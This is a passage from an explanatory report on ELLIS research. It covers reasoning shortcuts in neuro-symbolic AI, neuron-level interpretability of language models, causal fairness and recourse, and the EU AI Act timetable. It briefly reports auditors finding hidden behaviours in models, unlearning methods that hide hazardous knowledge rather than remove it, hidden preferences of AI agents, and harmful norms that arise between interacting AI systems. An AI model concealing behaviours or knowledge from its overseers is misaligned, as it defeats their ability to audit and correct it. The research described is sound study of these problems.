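More data of the same kind will never reveal the mistake, and the reversal is only one of many. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) count them in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A model could read each of the four input combinations as any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. Sixteen of these always give the right XOR, but 15 of those 16 misread the bits.

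The number of readings that give perfect labels grows very quickly. If M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, that label multiplies the count by M to the power of M. For example, a car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight combinations means "go" and seven mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 readings give perfect labels, and only one of them is correct.

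One driving model treats pedestrians as red lights. In ordinary traffic this causes no trouble, since the car has to stop for both. But if engineers reuse the model in an ambulance and add a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when people are on the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be worthless, because it would rely on the model's learned concept of a pedestrian.

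This happens in trained models as well as in theory. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), Marconato, Teso and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the XOR of three bits and found that it had learned the wrong concepts. Wrong concepts do no harm if a developer only needs accurate labels that obey the rules, but they undermine the Semantic programme's goal of symbols that people can read and reuse.

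### What the remedies cost

An architecture that reads each bit separately with the same network removes 14 of the 15 XOR shortcuts, leaving only the reversal. Changing the task from XOR to addition removes that one too, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums. The same argument covers the digits from 0 to 9, provided the training data include pairs of identical digits. DeepProbLog's showcase task is therefore one of the safe cases, and success on it is weak evidence of success on tasks like driving.

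Even in the safe cases, a model with a small label error can have a larger concept error. For k inputs, the known bound on the concept error grows with the k-th root of the label error. With two input digits, reducing the label error a hundredfold lowers the bound only tenfold.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. For XOR with a shared network, one image labelled as a 0 is enough to rule out the reversal. A driving dataset needs far more labels, and people have to mark the pedestrians and lights in each picture. Because this takes so much work, developers usually train on the final labels alone.

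Another remedy is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts, since a wrong reading must then fit all of them. If the XOR model must also predict whether both bits are 1, only three of the 15 shortcuts remain, even without a shared network, and these confuse only which image shows the 1. Training on several tasks worked very well in the experiments of *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), also by Marconato, Teso and colleagues, but finding or designing suitable related tasks may be impractical.

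A third option is to make the model reconstruct its input from its concepts. This needs no labels and stops the model from assigning the same concepts to different inputs. But a model with reversed bits can still reconstruct the images perfectly, because reversing them loses no information.

When developers can't remove the shortcuts, they can still look for them. Before training, they can count the shortcuts a set of rules allows. They can also build a model that spreads its probability over several readings that fit the labels equally well. Such a model would be unsure whether it is seeing a red light or a pedestrian but sure about the green light, so the developers would know which concepts to label.

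In 2026, Takemura and colleagues proposed a quick test for shortcuts, based on whether swapping two concept values turns one valid reading into another. The test can show that a task has shortcuts but cannot rule them out. In the August 2026 version of their review, Marconato and colleagues still describe finding an effective remedy without high labelling costs as an open problem.

### Reading the neurons instead

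Researchers can also train a network in the usual way and study its insides afterwards. A *neuron* is a unit of the network that produces a number for each piece of text, or *token*. For years, many researchers considered single neurons unreadable because the same neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things, so they trained a second model, usually a *sparse autoencoder*, to break the network's activity into features that are easier to read.

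Work from 2026, mostly by companies rather than the ELLIS programme, suggests that this indirect approach is often unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's behaviour can be explained with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

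In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main part of a larger Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given one of these descriptions, another model could distinguish text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

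*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the output. One neuron promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Single neurons may be readable, but models have a lot of them. The pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left an always-active part of their model untouched. If that part is counted,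 they kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 8%. Nobody can read an explanation with hundreds of thousands of parts, so people will need software to summarise it and will have to trust the summary.

Neuro-symbolic models give short explanations, and their rules can guarantee some behaviour, but people name the concepts before the model learns what they mean. Researchers who study neurons choose the name afterwards and test it against what makes the neuron fire. The same test would expose many reasoning shortcuts, such as a "red light" concept that responds to pedestrians. But knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't guarantee that the model will stop for pedestrians.

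### Language models and practical use

Neurons have the advantage of working with existing language models without any rebuilding or retraining. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to steer models about as well as trained methods do and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it.

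So far, symbols have been more useful around a language model than inside it. Two seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, discussed this in 2025. The first, in July, had 34 participants. Its report, *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, leaves open whether language models themselves count as neuro-symbolic. The second, in November, had 23 participants and focused on practical use. According to *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, by Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen, language models can turn text into formal knowledge cheaply, and symbolic tools can check what the models write.

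Participants acknowledged that their field still relies on artificial problems such as adding handwritten digits, and one group warned against benchmarks that make neuro-symbolic methods look good without reflecting real needs. Software is another obstacle. An earlier toolkit, Pylon, attracted few users despite its capabilities, and Manhaeve and others are now developing two new ones, ULLER and DeepLog. The healthcare group concluded that neuro-symbolic systems don't guarantee trustworthiness, though they may help with parts of it.

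The most promising applications use only a little logic. For example, a developer can force a language model's output into a fixed data format. In robotics, a symbolic checker can examine a language model's plan and return any errors so the model can try again, a method the participants nicknamed "prompt and pray". They also cited work in which encoding constraints raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, a big improvement but still far from safe.

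Amazon sells checks that compare a language model's answers with formal rules. The logic is exact, but ordinary language first has to be translated into it. A wrong translation is much like a reasoning shortcut, because it leads to a valid proof about the wrong thing. Byron Cook of Amazon told the seminar that the company translates the same text more than once and checks whether the versions are logically equivalent. This catches misreadings that vary between attempts but, like semantic entropy, can miss an error that the model makes every time.

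## How does the Human-centric programme study fairness, causality and accountability?

A model can be robust and interpretable and still treat people unfairly. For example, if a bank's past lending was prejudiced, a model trained on its records may continue the prejudice. The Human-centric programme studies such decisions from the perspective of the people they affect.

### From automated decisions to groups of people and machines

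The programme's three directors helped organise a workshop at NeurIPS in December 2019. According to NeurIPS's *Workshop on Human-Centric Machine Learning*, each invited speaker was to address one problem, such as fairness or privacy, in a particular field, such as medicine or welfare. A second workshop, in May 2021, focused on how algorithms treat disadvantaged communities and how machine learning could help people do better work instead of replacing them (ELLIS, 2021). The organisers also questioned the habit of taking the goals of an algorithm's owner for granted.

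In July 2021 the programme held an online workshop on causality and ethics with two other programmes, including Robust. ELLIS (2021) described causality and ethics as mostly separate fields that were starting to overlap because developers were using models for decisions with serious consequences.

The programme next took up regulation. ELLIS Alicante's *ELLIS HCML Workshop 2023* (2023) lists a brainstorm about "upcoming AI regulation" and the "existential risks" of AI among the aims, and the Helsinki workshop in June 2024 had the same item. No talk title from either year mentions existential risks, and most of the talks were still about fairness, interpretability and how people use a model's advice.

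By May 2026, much of the programme's agenda concerned language models. That month it held an online workshop on safe and secure AI with the Prague, Lviv and Alicante units, where Mykola Pechenizkiy spoke about misleading safety benchmarks and Krishna Gummadi about the hidden preferences of AI agents (full schedule in ELLIS Unit Prague, 2026). The programme held its own workshop in Alicante eight days later. The safety of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, was also a subject that month.

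According to ELLIS Alicante's *Towards Human-Centered AI* (2026), the Alicante participants agreed that a "human-in-the-loop", a person who checks or approves what a machine proposes, is no longer sufficient. They wanted accountability to cover whole systems of people, machines and institutions. Much of the support for this view was argument. For instance, Bruno Lepri spoke about harmful norms that emerge when generative AI systems interact, which a person checking one output at a time could easily miss.

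The closing speaker, Tom Lenaerts of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, had experimental evidence. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) tested 18 language models on news headlines about men and women, young and old people, and white and African American people. Half the headlines were genuine, and the other half had the two groups swapped. The average person in an earlier study judged 55% of the headlines correctly, compared with 72% for the best model, GPT-4o.

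But the models tended to make the same mistakes. Abels and Lenaerts measured this with a statistic called Q, which compares two judges:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) / (both right × both wrong + only A right × only B right)

Suppose two judges each get 60 of 100 headlines right. If their errors are independent, they should both be right on 36 and both wrong on 16, and each should be the only one right on 24, which gives a Q of zero. If they are both right on 50 and both wrong on 30, each is the only one right on 10, and Q is (1,500 − 100) / (1,500 + 100) = 0.875. Q averaged 0.855 for pairs of models and 0.387 for pairs of people, so a second model adds much less new information than a second person.

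Accuracy for groups of eight was as follows:

| Group | Simple average | Weights learned for each topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 75% |
| Strongest models | 65% | 75% |
| People and strongest models | 68% | 81% |

Mixed groups with learned weights also lost most of the models' tendency to believe good news about white people more readily. However, the weights were learned from headlines with known answers, which many real decisions don't have. With simple averages and randomly chosen models, mixed groups did slightly worse than models alone. Abels and Lenaerts also used only one dataset and models that are now old.

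Stronger models may change the result. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), copies of Gemini, the best model, reached more accurate answers through discussion than a group of different models did. Variety helps little when one member is much better than the others and they share its biases. But these groups included no people, and a person's errors differ more from a model's than another model's do.

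In the main experiment, the average person was less accurate than every model, which suggests that a single reviewer may be a weak safeguard. But the experiment pooled independent ratings, so it didn't test whether people catch a model's mistakes.

### What would have to change?

Much of the programme's technical work on fairness uses a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes and from background factors that nobody has measured. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use this example:

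savings = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects savings, such as an inheritance. A bank approves a loan if salary + 5 × savings reaches 225,000. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 scores 200,000, so the bank refuses.

*Algorithmic recourse* means the actions a person could take to reverse such a decision. The usual method looks for the smallest change in the applicant's data that would win approval and treats each number as independent of the others. Either salary has to rise by 25,000, to 100,000, while savings stay fixed, or savings have to rise by 5,000.

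The causal model gives easier advice, in three steps:

1. Work out the background factors from the data. Here U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Change the variable in question. Set salary to 85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a rise of 10,000 is enough. Each extra unit of salary adds 2.5 points, 1 directly and 1.5 through savings.

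Advice that ignores causes can also fail. If a model associates altitude with better rice yields, a farmer might move a field uphill, but the colder air could cancel the benefit.

Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit data. One 32-year-old man could get approval by waiting a year and borrowing 800 dollars less, whereas the usual method's advice was to wait six years. For 50 rejected applicants, the usual advice took on average 39% or 65% more effort to follow, depending on the bank's model. These comparisons assume that the researchers' causal equations, estimated with simple regressions, are right.

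Isabel Valera, one of the three authors, co-organised the 2019 workshop, and Lepri spoke about recourse at the one in 2023.

### Counterfactual fairness

The same three steps can test a decision for discrimination. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another protected group. Chris Russell, an early fellow of the programme, is a co-author, and Adrian Weller, one of its directors, commented on the paper. The definition is:

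P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected attribute, such as race, and X is the person's other data. The arrow means setting the attribute to a value and recalculating everything it affects. The left side uses the person's real group a, and the right side uses any other group a′. The equation must hold for every possible prediction y.

A model can be unfair to people of one race even if its data leaves out race. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and people of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. An insurer that looks only at the car will overcharge them. Suppose also that a driver's taste for red equals their aggression score, plus 2 if they belong to this group. A member with a taste of 5 then has an aggression score of 3. In the other group, the same driver would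 have a taste of 3 but the same aggression score, so a premium based on aggression is fair. The insurer needs to know the driver's race to calculate that score from their taste for red.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect. Such information is often scarce, so Kusner and colleagues estimate hidden factors instead. They tested this by predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. One version took each student's earlier grades and entrance test score, subtracted the part that race and sex predicted, and used what remained. Its typical error was 0.918, about 5% higher than the 0.873 of a model that used everything.

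### Can anyone check the causal model?

The main objection is that people can disagree about the causal model, and data cannot fully settle the disagreement. Another version of the law-school model includes a hidden factor, knowledge, that is independent of race and sex. Someone who believes that unequal schools affect knowledge would draw the model differently and get a different "fair" prediction.

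Even a perfect experiment can't always show whether a test is counterfactually fair. Suppose half the people in each of two groups pass. Group membership might make no difference to anyone, or everyone who passed might have failed in the other group and everyone who failed might have passed. Only the first case is counterfactually fair, but both would produce the same pass rates, even if an experimenter could assign people to groups at random.

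Kusner and colleagues accept that these assumptions are untestable and call for provisional models that researchers revise as evidence comes in. They also suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once. They answer critics who doubt that race or sex can be a cause by saying that each term stands for many specific changes, some of which are testable, such as changing the name on a job application. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) adds that causal models make explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness.

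This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't give a regulator a way to confirm them. Requiring fairness under several models helps only if at least one of those models is close to the truth.

A wrong causal model leads to bad recourse advice. If the loan applicant saves 10% of a rise instead of 30%, the extra 10,000 adds only 1,000 to their savings. The new score is 215,000 and the bank refuses again. The applicant would have needed a rise of about 16,700.

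Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) that no amount of data can in general guarantee successful advice if the action affects other variables and the true equations are unknown. They then simulated loan applications with known equations. Advice based on an assumed linear model worked for 19%, 80% or 94% of people, depending on the type of model the bank used. A method that averages over many possible equations and leaves a safety margin worked for everyone in this test, and required only slightly larger changes than advice based on the true equations. However, the method still requires knowing which variables affect which, and that no hidden factor affects several of them.

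### When equal numbers leave people worse off

Companies can check fairness without causal models by comparing results between groups. *Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in each group. *Equal opportunity* requires the same approval rate for the people in each group who deserve approval, such as those who would repay a loan. *Predictive parity* requires approved people to repay equally often in each group.

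These measures conflict when the groups have different *base rates*, the share of people who would repay. Suppose 50 of 100 people would repay in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, a model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. In the first group it approves 40 good borrowers and 10 bad ones, so 80% of the loans succeed. In the second it approves 16 of each, so 50% succeed. To raise this to 80% without turning away more good borrowers, the bank could approve only 4 of the second group's 80 bad borrowers. It would then approve 5% of bad borrowers in the second group and 20% in the first, so the error rates would be unequal. When base rates differ, only a perfect model could equalise both the error rates and the share of loans that succeed.

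Kusner and colleagues respond that the difference in base rates may result from discrimination, for example by employers, and that a fair decision should not use the effects of that discrimination. If the causal model is right, this removes the conflict in theory, but the bank still has to cover the losses from unpaid loans.

A prediction that uses only background factors independent of group is counterfactually fair and also satisfies demographic parity. Some critics therefore considered the two criteria essentially the same, which *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes. Satisfying demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. For example, a bank could approve 30% of each group by choosing the best applicants from one and drawing lots in the other.

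Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) found in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness methods often achieve equality partly by making the better-off group worse off, which they call levelling down. Suppose a screening system identifies 80% of future lung cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients. A hospital raises the second figure to 70% by calling in more of the uncertain cases. If raising it further would cause too many false alarms, the hospital can still close the gap by lowering the figure for white patients to 70%. This last change makes the system miss ten more of every hundred cancers in white patients and doesn't benefit any Black patients.

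Developers rarely intend this. They usually look for the most accurate model that makes the groups equal, and changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. The most accurate solution is therefore to raise some scores in one group and lower some in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this happen with standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most methods lowered the detection rate for every group. Reports often give only the gap between groups, which hides such losses.

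Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum rate for every group. A hospital could require the system to find at least 75% of cancers in each group, without lowering the rate for groups already above that. This reduces accuracy somewhat, usually through more false alarms, and someone still has to choose the minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be right where people compete for something scarce, such as university places, and long-standing privilege keeps some of them out. Cancer detection is different because finding one person's cancer rarely requires missing another's.

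### What the law requires, and when

The programme aims for certifiable decisions, and the EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, makes part of that aim a legal duty for *high-risk* uses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these uses include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny people a loan.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions, and the systems must cope with errors and resist attacks, including adversarial examples. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it.

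None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable. The main dates are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans, including social scoring | February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 |
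| Ban on AI that creates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as credit scoring | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 |

Banks welcomed the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Under the Act, a bank must now tell customers when they are chatting with a machine, but it has another year before its credit scoring must meet those rules.

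At the 2023 workshop, Aurelio López-Tarruella, who teaches law in Alicante, asked in the title of his talk whether the Act's requirements were "Technically Feasible". The question became more relevant with the delay, which was partly due to missing technical standards. Companies that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only bought time and that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive.

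The duties may still be possible to meet, even though the standards are late. Measuring a credit model's accuracy is routine, and an auditor can compare its error rates between groups. Robustness is harder to certify, because tests cover only the attacks and changes that somebody thought of. Oversight may be harder still. A provider can show that a stop button works, but the Alicante participants doubted that having a person in the loop is enough. Checking whether it is would mean measuring how often real reviewers notice the model's mistakes.
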